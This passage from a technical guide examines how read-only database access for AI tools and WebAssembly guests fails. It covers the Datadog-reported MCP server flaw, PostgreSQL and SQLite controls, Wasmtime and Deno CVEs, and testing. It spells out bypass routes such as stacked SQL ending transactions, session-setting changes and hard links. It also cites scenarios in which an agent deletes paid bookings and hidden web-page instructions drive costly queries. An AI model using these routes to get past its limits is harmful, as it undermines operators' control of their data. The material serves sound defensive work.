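|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases version 0.1.0 with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A security researcher reports it through HackerOne, a service for reporting flaws |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of that report, sends another one with a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | The engineer sends the patch to Zed Industries, which maintains its own copy of the server and releases a fixed version the same day |
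| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes its source code and archives the server, but leaves the published packages unpatched |
| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic's deprecation of the server takes effect |

The first report came six months before Anthropic's fix. When Datadog published the case, users were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week (the post also gives 20,000) from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. They were also downloading the Docker image about 1,000 times a week.

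### Why a restricted account doesn't protect the session

Datadog recommends a restricted database account in any case, but calls it a partial mitigation. With a SELECT-only role, the command to drop the schema would have failed even after the read-only transaction ended. A query that ended the transaction could still change the session's settings, and the unpatched server's connection pool shared sessions between calls.

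In Datadog's demonstration, the input ends the transaction and sets the statement timeout to one millisecond. Any later query on that connection fails if it takes longer, including queries from other users. The problem lasts until the pool replaces the connection, which by default happens after it has been idle for ten seconds. On a busy server, that could take a long time.

A PostgreSQL role can't stop a user from changing the time limit. A role's rights apply to objects such as tables, sequences and functions, but the time limit is a session setting that every user can change, so there is no right for an administrator to revoke.

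The time limit affects only availability, but other settings affect what later queries read. If the guest changes the order in which PostgreSQL searches schemas, the next query for "sales" may read a different table with the same name. Creating a temporary table called "sales" has the same effect, since PostgreSQL normally searches temporary tables first. The user then gets a wrong answer even though the stored data is intact.

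Prepared statements solve part of the problem of guest changes persisting in a session. If the guest changes a setting inside a transaction, the setting reverts when the host rolls the transaction back. But the guest can also take an advisory lock, whose meaning the application defines, and hold it for the whole session, even after a rollback. Closing the connection releases the lock. PostgreSQL's DISCARD ALL command also releases it, resets settings, and removes temporary tables and prepared statements. The command is faster than opening a new connection, so a host with many short queries may prefer it.

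### Is a driver's read-only setting a hard boundary?

*SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a service that turns questions into PostgreSQL queries and repairs those that fail. The service connects through psycopg, a PostgreSQL driver for Python, and turns on the driver's read-only setting immediately after connecting. Ijaz calls this "a hard boundary enforced by the database driver" and says the database will reject any INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or DROP that the model writes.

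This is right for a single statement, but the driver only adds READ ONLY to the command that opens each transaction, and PostgreSQL rejects the writes. The setting therefore has the same weaknesses as any other read-only transaction. In autocommit mode, where the driver doesn't open transactions itself, the setting has no effect on ordinary statements.

Psycopg also accepts several statements in one string if the call has no separate parameters, and SQL from a model usually needs none because its values are already in the text. Unless other code prevents it, the input can end the transaction and then write, as in the Datadog case. Ijaz's list of safety mechanisms includes a limit on returned rows, separate storage for each chat, access keys and a rollback after every error, but no restriction to one statement and no SELECT-only role.

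Ijaz tested the service's accuracy, speed and memory use on 75 questions about synthetic databases and 437 from the BIRD benchmark. None of the tests attempted a write, so they provide no evidence for the claim. The repair loop should be tested separately. When a query fails, the service passes PostgreSQL's error message to the model and asks for a corrected query, with up to five attempts in the full configuration. If the error is that the transaction is read-only, the model may try to fix it by writing SQL that gets out of the transaction.

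Ijaz also says, correctly, that the setting is more reliable than prompt instructions. A SELECT-only role and prepared statements would bring the boundary much closer to a hard one.

### What a SELECT-only role can and can't do

A role in PostgreSQL starts with few rights, and the administrator adds what it needs. For the sales-report tool, the set-up could look like this:

```
CREATE ROLE sales_reader LOGIN CONNECTION LIMIT 5;
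GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO sales_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO sales_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.sales, reporting.products TO sales_reader;
ALTER ROLE sales_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE sales_reader SET statement_timeout = '10s';
```

The second to fourth lines grant the three rights that AWS recommends for read-only use, and the fifth adds a read-only default. The last two lines set defaults that the guest can change, so they protect mainly against mistakes. The host should log in directly as sales_reader, because if it logs in with a stronger account and then switches to sales_reader, the guest can switch back.

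The role also has every right that PostgreSQL gives to PUBLIC, the group that includes all roles. By default, PUBLIC may create temporary tables and call any newly created function. To take such a right away from sales_reader, an administrator has to revoke it from PUBLIC and grant it again to the roles that need it. PUBLIC may also create large objects, PostgreSQL's storage for big binary values. These outlast the session, so a role with no write rights on any table can still write to the database. Current versions refuse to create large objects in a read-only transaction.

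Functions are the largest gap. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's rights, so a DELETE inside it fails for sales_reader. But if the author marks the function SECURITY DEFINER, PostgreSQL runs it with its owner's rights. Developers use this to let people do one specific thing, such as recording a login, without giving them access to the whole table.

Let G(r) be the set of writes that role r's own rights allow, F(r) the SECURITY DEFINER functions it can call, directly or through other functions and views, and B(f) the writes that function f can make with its owner's rights. The writes that the role can cause inside the database are then at most

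W(r) = G(r) ∪ ⋃ B(f), taken over all f in F(r).

Withholding write rights from a role stops only its direct writes. The role can still write by calling a function that runs with its owner's rights, so a no-write guarantee also requires someone to review those functions or withdraw the right to call them. KeyKOS addressed the same problem with its sense key, which makes read-only access transitive. A read-only transaction also covers writes made through functions, because PostgreSQL applies it to the statements inside every function, whoever owns the function.

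#### How much does the role reduce the risk?

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies a method for assessing agent risks to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In its scenario, which involves no attacker, the developer of a booking platform lets the assistant send any SQL to the production database. The developer asks it to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The model omits the condition "unpaid", so the assistant also cancels paid bookings, customers get false notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds.

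This accident requires both a faulty query from the model and a database that executes it. The method takes the lower of the two likelihoods. Van hamme and colleagues rate the faulty query as Moderate and its execution as High, so

likelihood = min(Moderate, High) = Moderate.

Combined with a High impact, this likelihood gives a High risk, 6 on a scale up to 9. A read-only role reduces the likelihood of execution from High to Low, which lowers the overall likelihood to Low and the risk to Moderate, or 3. The paper says the role eliminates the unwanted action, but the risk can't fall below 3 with a High impact because Low is the bottom of the paper's likelihood scale.

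These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, and they depend on the impact rating chosen. Another table in the same work rates accidental damage to the database as only Moderate in impact. With that rating, the work's risk matrix would give 4 without the role and 2 with it. The role clearly lowers the score under either rating, but the exact scores mean little.

The role does not block expensive queries. In a second scenario, hidden instructions on a web page make the assistant join the bookings table to itself in every possible combination. This is an ordinary SELECT, but it can use up the server's capacity and take the booking platform down. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk 9 (Very High). They reduce it to 3 with a time limit on queries, a limit on connections, and a check of PostgreSQL's cost estimate before the query runs.

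Their time limit is the same setting that Datadog changed to one millisecond, and a guest could also raise it. The host therefore needs its own timer and should cancel the query when time runs out. The cost check also belongs in the host. It helps against careless queries, but PostgreSQL's estimate can be far too low, particularly if the query calls a function that does a lot of work.

### Links to other databases

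A query on one database can change a second database linked to it. The PostgreSQL extension postgres_fdw presents tables on another server as if they were local. Until April 2026, it always opened a read-write transaction on the other server, even if the local transaction was read-only. If a linked table was really a view on the other server that called a function that wrote data, reading it from a read-only transaction changed the remote data. Fujita explains in *postgres_fdw* (2026) that this had been possible since the extension first appeared.

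Fujita's change opens the remote transaction in the same mode as the local one. PostgreSQL's developers applied it only to the development version because some applications may depend on the old behaviour, so the supported older versions still have the flaw. When proposing the change for version 19, Fujita noted that a trigger that runs at login on the remote server can still write. In another message titled *postgres_fdw*, Fujii reported further gaps on 10 September 2026. One is that read-only mode doesn't take effect for a cursor (a query whose rows the client fetches in portions) that is already open. A host that makes the transaction read-only from the start shouldn't encounter this.

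A second extension, dblink, lets a query send SQL to another database over a separate connection, where the local transaction's read-only mode doesn't apply. Fujita mentions dblink as an option for applications that want to keep writing remotely from read-only transactions. The connection can also lead back to the same database, and SQL sent over it runs outside the read-only transaction.

With both extensions, the remote account's privileges limit what a query can do on the remote server. An operator who needs the link should give it a SELECT-only role there too, and review the functions on that server. An operator who doesn't need it can more simply leave dblink out of the database and give the tool's role no access to linked tables.

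### Physical replicas

A physical replica is a second server that continuously copies the first, called the primary. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* says that all connections to the replica are strictly read-only. The replica refuses the table and schema changes that a read-only transaction refuses. It also refuses changes to temporary tables, requests for numbers from any sequence, notifications, and attempts to switch a transaction to read-write.

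The PostgreSQL replica is stricter because it changes its data only by replaying the primary's log of changes. It can't add its own entries to the log or assign the transaction numbers that changes to rows require. A guest can't gain write access by ending its transaction, because the next one on the replica is read-only too.

A replica still allows some side effects. COPY TO works, so a role with permission to write server files can write them on the replica's machine. Sessions can change their settings. Stored functions and dblink can write outside the replica, including to the primary if they connect to it with an account that can write there.

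A replica also stops being read-only if an administrator promotes it to primary after the original primary fails. Existing sessions stay connected and can then start read-write transactions, so a host's pooled connections to the replica would become connections to the live database. The host should therefore use a SELECT-only role on the replica too. The administrator has to create that role on the primary, because the replica accepts no GRANT commands, and replication then copies the role along with the rest of the data.

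Replicas also keep most of the load from heavy queries away from the live system, but their data lags behind by a measurable amount. The lag hardly affects a report on March, but it matters when someone asks whether a correction made a moment ago went through. The replica may also cancel a long query that conflicts with changes arriving from the primary. One setting avoids many of these cancellations by making the primary keep old versions of rows for longer. Queries on the replica can then make the primary's tables grow, although they can't change the data in them.

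### SQLite

SQLite is a library that runs inside the host's process and keeps each database in an ordinary file. It has no server or accounts, so an administrator can't create a SELECT-only role. The host has more direct control, because it calls the library and can inspect each statement after compilation.

The strongest basic control is to open the file with the read-only flag, which no SQL statement can change later. The guest can still create temporary tables and attach other database files to the connection with ATTACH, but SQLite opens those files read-only too. If the host instead requests read-only access through a parameter in the filename, the restriction may cover only that file, so the host should refuse ATTACH. VACUUM INTO can write a copy of the database to a new file even from a read-only connection.

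The query_only setting makes SQLite refuse CREATE, DELETE, DROP, INSERT and UPDATE on an otherwise writable connection. A host can use it to protect the database during part of a session. But the guest can switch it off with one line of SQL, as it can with PostgreSQL's read-only default, and SQLite can still commit earlier changes while the setting is on.

The authorizer is a function in the host that SQLite calls while it compiles a statement. SQLite reports each action the statement would take, such as reading a column, deleting from a table, calling a function, attaching a file or changing a setting. If the action comes from a view or trigger, SQLite also reports which one. The host can allow the action, refuse the whole statement or, for a column read, let the query run with NULL in place of the column's values. This has the advantages of the approved lists in a text check, but SQLite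 does the parsing and has already resolved the names. A cautious policy allows reads from specific tables and calls to reviewed functions, and refuses everything else.

After compilation, the host can call sqlite3_stmt_readonly, which reports whether the statement directly changes the database file. It has several documented exceptions:

- It returns true for a SELECT that calls a function supplied by the host, even if that function runs a DELETE. The same applies to virtual tables, whose contents come from code instead of the file.
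- It returns true for BEGIN, COMMIT and ROLLBACK, because they only determine when the changes of other statements take effect.
- It returns true for ATTACH and DETACH. On a writable connection, ATTACH can create an empty file.
- It returns false for statements that might write but don't, such as an UPDATE that matches no rows.

The check does catch VACUUM INTO, which the read-only flag does not block. Stacked statements are also easy to stop, because SQLite compiles only the first statement in a string and returns the position where the rest begins. The host can refuse the call if anything is left.

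### Which control covers which effect

The table covers each control used alone, with its usual defaults. SQLite stores its counters as rows and has no separate sequences.

| Control | Rows and schema | Sequences | Server files and programs | Other databases | Session settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL read-only transaction | Refuses changes, also inside functions, until it ends | Refuses changes to permanent ones | Allows COPY TO | Allows writes through dblink | Allows changes |
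| PostgreSQL read-only default | As above, until the session switches it off | As above | As above | As above | Allows changes |
| PostgreSQL SELECT-only role | Refuses changes, except through SECURITY DEFINER functions; allows large objects | Refuses changes, with the same exception | Refuses without a special right | Depends on the account at the far end | Allows changes |
| PostgreSQL physical replica | Refuses changes, even to temporary tables | Refuses changes | Allows COPY TO | Allows writes through dblink | Allows changes |
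| SQLite read-only flag | Refuses changes, except to temporary tables | – | Allows VACUUM INTO | Opens attached files read-only | Allows changes |
| SQLite query_only | Refuses changes until the guest switches it off | – | Lets ATTACH create an empty file | Covers attached files | Allows changes |
| SQLite authorizer | Refuses what the host's function rejects | – | Can refuse | Can refuse ATTACH | Can refuse |
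| sqlite3_stmt_readonly | Reports direct changes only | – | Reports VACUUM INTO but not ATTACH | Reports direct changes in attached files | Misses most changes |

COPY TO still requires a special right in the first, second and fourth rows, so adding a SELECT-only role blocks it. None of these controls limits the work that an ordinary SELECT can cause.

### Are database grants enough?

PostgreSQL's developers disagree about whether grants are the right tool for restricting an agent. Arye asked for a connection that is permanently read-only. The host usually sets up the connection and the model only writes the SQL, so the model could not remove a restriction set when the connection is made. Eisentraut, who had proposed read-only transactions in 2003, objected that read-only mode is "a transaction property, not an access control system". He thought that if the existing grants are insufficient,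 the developers should improve them and keep them separate from read-only mode.

Some of the objections are about convenience. One participant points out that PostgreSQL has no simple way to copy only an existing role's read rights to a new role and keep the copy up to date. The person who wants such a role often isn't allowed to create one. PostgreSQL's built-in pg_read_all_data role can read everything, but it would also let the sales-report tool read the payroll tables. Andres Freund adds a case unrelated to AI. An administrator may want to stop all writes for a few minutes before a planned switch to another server, and changing every grant and then restoring it would be a poor way to do that.

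Momjian, another PostgreSQL developer, raises the more basic objection that the permission system assumes anyone with an account deserves a minimum of trust, whereas an MCP tool may deserve none beyond the right to read. He says such a user perhaps shouldn't have temporary tables or SECURITY DEFINER functions, and doubts that grants are restrictive enough. Another participant suggests that people really want a session that behaves as if connected to a replica.

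Lepikhov wrote a small module, safesession, that does nearly what Arye asked for. Once the program that manages the connections loads it, the session stays read-only until it ends, even for a superuser. The module would have stopped the write in the Datadog case. But it uses PostgreSQL's ordinary definition of read-only, so it does not restrict COPY TO, dblink or session settings. The project is also new and has only one developer. When a colleague asked whether a certain function could bypass the module, the response was to add one test.

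Eisentraut has the better argument about preventing lasting changes to the database. A missing right stays missing no matter what SQL the guest sends or how many transactions it ends. Momjian's examples show that the administrator also has to revoke default rights and review functions, but that is still part of managing grants. An operator who can't do that review has a good reason to add a read-only transaction, even though it isn't access control.

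Grants can't reset a session before its next use or enforce a time limit that the guest is allowed to change. If ten agents share the sales_reader account and its five connections, one agent can occupy all five. Separate accounts solve this for a few permanent tools, but not for hundreds of agents that each exist for a few minutes. The host can count queries per agent, set the time limit and close the session.

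A well-reviewed SELECT-only role keeps the rows safe even if the host fails to reset a session or lets through a stacked statement. But if the role has write rights by mistake, a host gate that accepts free-form SQL offers no such protection.

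## How do faults in the gate let writes through?

Most faults in a gate happen when the host checks one thing and then does another. In 2026, Wasmtime's file functions could approve a request as a read and then have the operating system empty the file. In 2025, the JavaScript runtime Deno checked the database file a script opened, but not the other files the script's SQL opened afterwards. Database permissions would not have stopped either write, because both databases were plain files.

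### A read-only file that a guest could empty

Suppose the company keeps its sales data in a SQLite file, sales.db, and the supplier of the sales-report tool has compiled SQLite into the tool. The tool then reads the file through WASI's file functions and doesn't need db_query. Wasmtime supplies these functions in its wasmtime-wasi library, and the gate is the permission check inside those functions.

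The host grants the guest a directory before the guest starts. In the affected versions, the grant had two directory permissions and two file permissions. Docs.rs' *wasmtime-wasi 24.0.7* defines the directory permissions as READ, which lets the guest list the directory and open its files, and MUTATE, which lets it change the directory, for example by creating files. The file permissions, READ and WRITE, apply to every file the guest opens there.

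To open a file, the guest passes a path and any of four open flags. CREATE makes the file if it is missing, EXCLUSIVE fails if it already exists, DIRECTORY fails if the path isn't a directory, and TRUNCATE cuts the file to zero length. The guest separately requests permission to read or write the file once it is open.

Wasmtime kept two records while it processed these flags. One, `opts`, held the options for the operating system. The other, `open_mode`, was for Wasmtime's own permission check. In simplified form:

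```
if TRUNCATE in open_flags:
    opts.truncate = true
    opts.write = true
    open_mode += WRITE              # the repair: this line was missing
...
if WRITE in open_mode and WRITE not in file_permissions:   refuse
open the file with opts
```

Without the marked line, a guest could set TRUNCATE, request only read access, and pass the check, because `open_mode` contained only READ. The operating system then opened the file for writing and emptied it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) gives the missing line as the root cause. With the line added, the same call fails with a "not permitted" error.

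The flaw affected only hosts that granted MUTATE on the directory and READ without WRITE on its files. If the host withheld MUTATE, an earlier check rejected TRUNCATE, as the source code in Docs.rs' *wasmtime-wasi 45.0.2* shows. Wasmtime's command-line program wasn't affected because it always grants every file permission, so it never makes files read-only.

Wasmtime developer pchickey submitted the fix in *wasmtime / PR #13429 Fix wasmtime-wasi path_open(TRUNCATE...* (2026) on 21 May, and the project merged it 49 minutes later. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) lists a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and a CVE publication date of 15 June. An operator who watched only the CVE catalogue would have learned of the flaw 25 days after the fix became public.

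This one call empties sales.db, the file that holds all of the database's tables. SQLite accepts an empty file as a valid database without tables, so the next query fails because the sales table doesn't exist. That error looks more like a wrong path than lost data. SQLite's own protections don't help, since the guest sends no SQL and a hostile author can leave SQLite out of the tool. There is no transaction to roll back, so the company needs a backup to recover the data.

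### The same permission fails again

A second advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), followed on 8 July and describes how hard links and renames bypassed the same read-only file permission. A hard link is an additional name for an existing file, possibly in another directory.

For example, a host might grant a tool access to the directory "data", where sales.db and all other files are read-only, and to "work", where the tool may write. If the tool had MUTATE on both directories, it could create a hard link to sales.db in "work" and open the file under its new name. Wasmtime took the file permission from the directory the tool used to open the file, so it treated sales.db as writable. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime-Wasi package* describes the same hard-link route.

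Each call looked legitimate by itself, unlike in the truncate flaw, where Wasmtime misclassified a single call. The guest was allowed to change both directories and to write to files in "work". The mistake was to attach the file permission to the directory and then let the guest bring the file into a directory with broader rights. KeyKOS's designers had dealt with a similar problem in their transitive read-only keys.

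The two flaws need separate upgrades:

| Release line | First version without the truncate flaw | First version without the hard-link flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24.0.9 | 24.0.11 |
| 36 | 36.0.10 | 36.0.12 |
| 44 | 44.0.2 | none listed |
| 45 | 45.0.0 | 45.0.3 |
| 46 | 46.0.0 | 46.0.1 |

An operator who installed 44.0.2 because of the first flaw therefore has to move to a later line because of the second.

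Even without either flaw, combining MUTATE with read-only files was a poor choice for a database. MUTATE also allowed renames within the directory, so the tool could have renamed sales.db without changing its contents.

Newer versions of the library no longer offer that choice. Wasmtime's *FsPerms* documents a single setting for each directory, ReadOnly or ReadWrite. ReadOnly prevents a guest from truncating files and from creating or deleting files and links. Operators lose little, since the old rules already required both MUTATE and WRITE to create a file or write to one. The Wasmtime source also includes a check that refuses a link or rename between directories with different settings. This check is currently redundant because two earlier checks require ReadWrite on both sides, but it would matter if a developer added a third setting.

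Wasmtime's developers had simplified permissions once before. In WASI's original design, each file descriptor carried its own detailed list of rights. pchickey (2023), in *wasmtime / PR #6265 liberate wasi-common from Rights*, removed nearly all of this from Wasmtime's older WASI library, calling it "a failed experiment" that almost nobody had adopted. The change also removed the tests for those rights, except the read and write tests. There isn't enough evidence to blame the truncate flaw on this change, and even unused permissions add combinations that developers have to check.

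### An operation missing from the check

The example gate requires one fixed right for each function: READ for db_query and WRITE for db_exec. A function that opens files can't work like this, because the same function reads, creates or empties a file depending on its flags. The required right then depends on the arguments as well, so need(f) becomes need(f, args). The gate is safe only if

call f(args) can write ⇒ WRITE ∈ need(f, args).

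The truncate flaw broke this rule for one flag, because the call could write but Wasmtime required only READ.

The best remedy is to derive the required right from the operation the host is about to perform. Wasmtime had already set `opts.write` to true for the operating system. If the permission check had read that value, developers would not have had to update a second record. The fix adds the missing line but keeps both records, as does the newer source code. A developer who adds a fifth open flag could therefore make the same mistake, although reviewers who remember this one might catch it.

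The host should also deny by default. It can keep a table of the flags it supports and the right each one needs:

```
needs = {CREATE: {WRITE}, TRUNCATE: {WRITE}, EXCLUSIVE: {}, DIRECTORY: {}}

for each flag in open_flags:
    if flag not in needs:                    refuse
    if needs[flag] is not within rights:     refuse
```

The host then refuses any flag that isn't listed in the table, just as the strictest SQL check refuses any unlisted function. A wrong entry in the table still lets a write through, so the table needs its own review, which takes only a few minutes because the table is short.

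Deno had a similar omission for reads. A script needed read permission to look up a file's metadata, such as its size, by path. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-61786* (2025), the equivalent function for an already open file didn't apply this check, so a script that had opened a file only for writing could still get its metadata. This fault leaked information and didn't allow a write, but a write could get through the same way if a developer protected one function and overlooked another that does the same job.

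Some faults appear only when options are combined. Chainguard's *CGA-vc44-q5p6-vgwv* describes one in Wasmer, another WebAssembly runtime, where a guest that set both the create flag and the write right could follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) out of its granted directory. Testing each option separately could miss such a fault.

### Text that changes after the check

When the guest calls db_query, the SQL text is in the guest's memory. If the host reads the text once to check it and again to run it, the guest may be able to change it between the two reads, so that the host approves a SELECT but runs a DELETE.

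A module can swap the query text after the host has checked it if the module has several threads that share memory, since one thread can overwrite the text while another waits for db_query. It can also do so if the host calls back into the guest between the check and the query, perhaps to reserve space for the rows. Without such a callback, an ordinary module can't make the swap because it runs on one thread, which is paused until the host function returns.

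WebAssembly's threads proposal provides shared memory but no instruction that starts a thread, so a guest depends on the host for a second thread. Operators should check whether their host offers threads. Wasmtime enables the proposal by default, according to Julia's *Wasmtime provides unsound API access to a WebAssembly shared linear memory*. That advisory covers CVE-2025-64345, a related flaw in how host code could access shared guest memory. The access was "unsound" because the Rust compiler accepted the code as safe even though another thread might change the bytes during a read. The flaw does not itself bypass a permission check, but it shows that even a runtime's developers can mishandle memory that changes during a read.

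The remedy is to copy the arguments into the host's memory once and never look at the guest's copy again:

```
db_query(handle, sql_ptr, sql_len):
    conn = gate(db_query, handle, READ)
    sql  = copy(guest_memory, sql_ptr, sql_len)     # the only read
    if classify(sql) is not "read":     refuse
    return conn.run(sql)
```

Copying a few kilobytes takes far less time than a query. The position and length are safe from this attack because the guest passes them as numbers, not through memory. If query parameters arrive as a list of positions and lengths in guest memory, the host has to copy the list, check every position in its own copy, and then copy the values. If it checks the list in place, the guest can point an entry somewhere else after the check.

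### A handle that leads to the wrong entry

A handle table gives no protection if a number refers to another guest's entry, which can happen when a host reuses an old number or shares one table between guests. Keeping two tables that must match is a less obvious risk.

Wasmtime's WASI P1 code has two tables, one for the descriptor numbers that the guest uses and another for the host's underlying resources. The function fd_renumber moves an open file to a different number. In a flaw that GitLab lists for 2026, the function updated the guest's table but not the host's. Everything worked correctly from the guest's side, but the host kept resources open that it should have closed. In a 2025 flaw, certain calls to fd_renumber corrupted the state, and the next attempt to open a file made the host panic.

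Neither flaw let a guest write, but a similar mismatch in a database host could. For example, a host might keep rights in one table and connections in another, and an update might reach only the rights table. The gate would then find READ and WRITE for the inventory database under handle 2, approve db_exec, and run the statement on the sales connection, which the connection table still lists under handle 2.

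The example gate avoids this by storing the rights and the connection in a single entry and returning the connection from the same lookup that checks the rights. Developers sometimes split these up later for speed, so a comment in the code is worthwhile.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to do something for a caller that the caller has no right to do. Norm Hardy of KeyKOS introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed the write because it checked only the compiler's rights, not the user's.

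A database host holds connections and file rights that its guests lack, so there is always a risk that a fault in its checks will let a guest use them. Deno's SQLite module had such a fault. Deno runs scripts without file access unless the user grants it, but the Deno process itself has all the user's rights. The module checked that a script had permission for a file before opening it as a database. But the SQL statement ATTACH DATABASE makes SQLite open another file, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-48935* (2025) confirms that this bypassed the check for both reading and writing.

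In RustSec's example, the script opens an in-memory database, which needs no file permission. The script then attaches a file and creates a table in it, and SQLite writes to the disk with Deno's rights. OSV's *CVE-2025-48935* (2025) lists Deno versions from 2.2.0 as affected and 2.2.5 as fixed. RustSec rates the effect on integrity as low, which seems too low for anyone who keeps business data in a SQLite file.

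Deno correctly checked the path that a script passed to the open function, but it didn't check paths inside SQL text. A host that offers SQLite can refuse ATTACH in the authorizer or set SQLite's limit on attached databases to zero. A more thorough fix is to put the permission check in the replaceable layer through which SQLite opens all its files. A check there also covers VACUUM INTO and any statement that future versions add, though the host has to allow SQLite's own temporary and journal files.

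The example host has a confused deputy too. Its db_open_read function connects to whatever database the guest names, using a password that only the host has. The sales-report tool could simply ask for "payroll". It could then read the payroll tables, and also change them through db_query if the payroll account allows it. The host therefore needs a list of names for each guest:

```
db_open_read(name):
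    if db_open_read not in held:          refuse
    if name not in allowed_names:         refuse        # new
    return table.add(connect(name), rights={READ}, live=true)
```

A SELECT-only role helps here too, because a confused host can then still leak data but has few ways left to change any.

### A second route to the same data

Sometimes the gate in front of db_query works correctly, but the guest bypasses it. In the PocketOS case, an unrelated token was enough to delete the disk that held the database. A sandboxed tool may also be able to bypass the gate if the operator gives it access to a directory or a network connection as well as db_query.

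Directory grants are easy to get wrong when they overlap. The bug-tracker entry *WASI preopen ambiguity in POSIX-like runtimes can break path equivalence* reports a test in which the guest saw the host directory `a` as its root directory and `b` as /lib. Directory `a` also had its own lib subdirectory. The guest got `b` when it opened /lib directly, but when it opened the root first and went to lib from there, it got the subdirectory of `a`, which the second grant seemed to have replaced.

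The reporter doesn't consider this a bug in Wasmtime or a sandbox escape, since the first grant already included everything under `a`. The reporter is right, but operators can easily misread such a configuration. Someone might grant write access to a project folder and then read-only access to its data subfolder, expecting the narrower rule to take precedence. The guest can still reach sales.db through the project folder and write to it. The reporter suggests Wasmtime at least warn about overlapping grants, and perhaps reject them unless the operator explicitly allows them.

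Network access creates similar routes. Some database servers accept connections from their own machine without a password. If the host runs on that machine and lets a tool open network connections, the tool can log in directly, perhaps as an administrator. A host function that fetches web pages can also let a tool write to the database if the company has an internal web page for managing it. The fetch function is then another confused deputy, because the page accepts the request based on where it comes from.

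The remedy is to leave only one path to the database. The operator can keep database files, including backups, outside every directory the tool can access. The tool should have no network access, or access only to addresses the operator has listed. The operator has to check everything granted to the tool, not only its database functions. This is tedious but usually quick, because most query tools need little else.

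### Testing all 256 cases

The truncate flaw was simple enough for a small exhaustive test to find. There are four open flags, two directory permissions and two file permissions, each either on or off, so the number of cases is

2⁴ × 2² × 2² = 16 × 4 × 4 = 256.

The test tries every one of them and compares the stored data before and after:

```
for flags in subsets of {CREATE, DIRECTORY, EXCLUSIVE, TRUNCATE}:
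  for dir_perms in subsets of {READ, MUTATE}:
    for file_perms in subsets of {READ, WRITE}:
        make a fresh directory that contains sales.db
        before = names and contents of all files in it
        a new guest opens sales.db with flags, for reading, and closes it
        after  = names and contents of all files in it
        if MUTATE not in dir_perms or WRITE not in file_perms:
            require after == before
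```

The last condition applies to 192 of the 256 cases. In the other 64, the guest has both rights and some changes are legitimate. A gate that refuses everything would otherwise pass, so the test should confirm that at least one legitimate change succeeds, for example that TRUNCATE alone empties the file when the guest has every permission.

Comparing the data before and after a call is better than checking the return code, because the tester needs only one rule instead of an expected code for each case, and a call that changes the file before returning an error still fails the test.

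Tracing the source code without the repaired line shows which of the 256 cases fail. A case fails only when TRUNCATE is on, CREATE and DIRECTORY are off (either one leads to a refusal), and the guest has both directory permissions but lacks WRITE. EXCLUSIVE and the file's READ permission make no difference, so 2 × 2 = 4 cases fail. A random sample of 20 cases would miss all four about 72% of the time. A test that tried only fully read-only directories would always miss them, however many cases it ran. A computer can run all 256 cases quickly, so there is no reason to sample.

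The same method works for the example gate. For a call to db_query or db_exec, five conditions can each be true or false: the function is in the held set, the entry exists, the entry is live, it has the READ right, and it has the WRITE right. That makes 2⁵ = 32 cases for each function and 64 in total. The gate should allow db_exec in only two of its 32 cases, because the four conditions other than READ must all be true.

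The test should run against a copy of the real database with the real account. For db_query, it should send a DELETE as well as a SELECT, to check whether the account's permissions block writes that the gate lets through. With PostgreSQL, the tester should compare exported rows, schema and sequence values instead of the server's data files, because an ordinary SELECT can update internal markers in those files. Files that the server may write elsewhere need a separate comparison.

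### What the 256 cases leave out

The test finds only changes that can happen with the file and options it tries. Because sales.db always exists, CREATE never creates anything, and a gate that wrongly allowed new files would pass. Repeating every case with a missing file makes 512 cases. The guest also always requests read access. WASI has six descriptor flags that specify how the guest will use the file, and trying all 64 combinations raises the total to 32,768 cases, which is still feasible. Wasmtime has separate code for Windows in places, so the test should run on each operating system that the host supports.

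Testing more single calls would not have found the hard-link flaw, because it takes two directories and a series of calls. A tester would have to hard-link a file from one directory into the other, open the link, write to it, and check whether the original changed. Each directory has 2⁴ = 16 possible permission settings, so there are again 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. According to the 45.0.2 source code, eight of these pairs let the guest change a file it should only have been able to read. A tester would have to think of this series first, but random testing can find series that nobody thought of. The rule for judging the results is just as simple: if the guest has only read access to a file, the file must be unchanged at the end.

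Double-read faults depend on timing. A test with one thread never triggers them, and a test with two may need thousands of attempts before the second thread changes the memory between the host's check and its use. Inspecting the host's code for a second read of the same guest memory is more reliable than testing.

The test also covers only the routes that its author lists. Deno's flaw was in the text of an SQL statement, so testing every combination of file-opening options would not have revealed it. A tester can't list every SQL statement the way they can list four flags, so exhaustive testing of db_query covers only the handle and its rights.

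## What is left of the guarantee if the sandbox fails?

If guest code escapes from its sandbox, the gate no longer restricts it, and the no-write guarantee depends on what the host's database accounts are permitted to do. If the escaped code finds a connection with write access, it can change the data. If it finds only a SELECT-only connection, it can read a lot but change very little. Between April and November 2026, Wasmtime's developers disclosed at least five critical flaws that could allow an escape, so operators should plan for one.

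### What the gate takes for granted

The gate is ordinary host code that looks up an entry in the handle table and compares rights. It works only if the guest can't change that table and can't reach the database driver except by entering db_query at its start. Wasmtime has to enforce both conditions through the machine code it generates for the guest, because guest and host share one process and the processor normally lets all code in a process access the same memory.

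For memory, WebAssembly has a simple rule. Each access combines an index i, which the program calculates, with a fixed offset o, and reads or writes k bytes. If the guest's memory is M bytes long, the access is legal only if

i + o + k ≤ M.

Any access outside the guest's memory must trap. The compiler can add code to check the address before each access, but this slows the program down. By default, Wasmtime instead reserves 4 GiB of addresses for the guest's memory and surrounds them with guard pages, which are addresses with no memory behind them. An access to an unused address causes a hardware fault, which Wasmtime turns into a trap.

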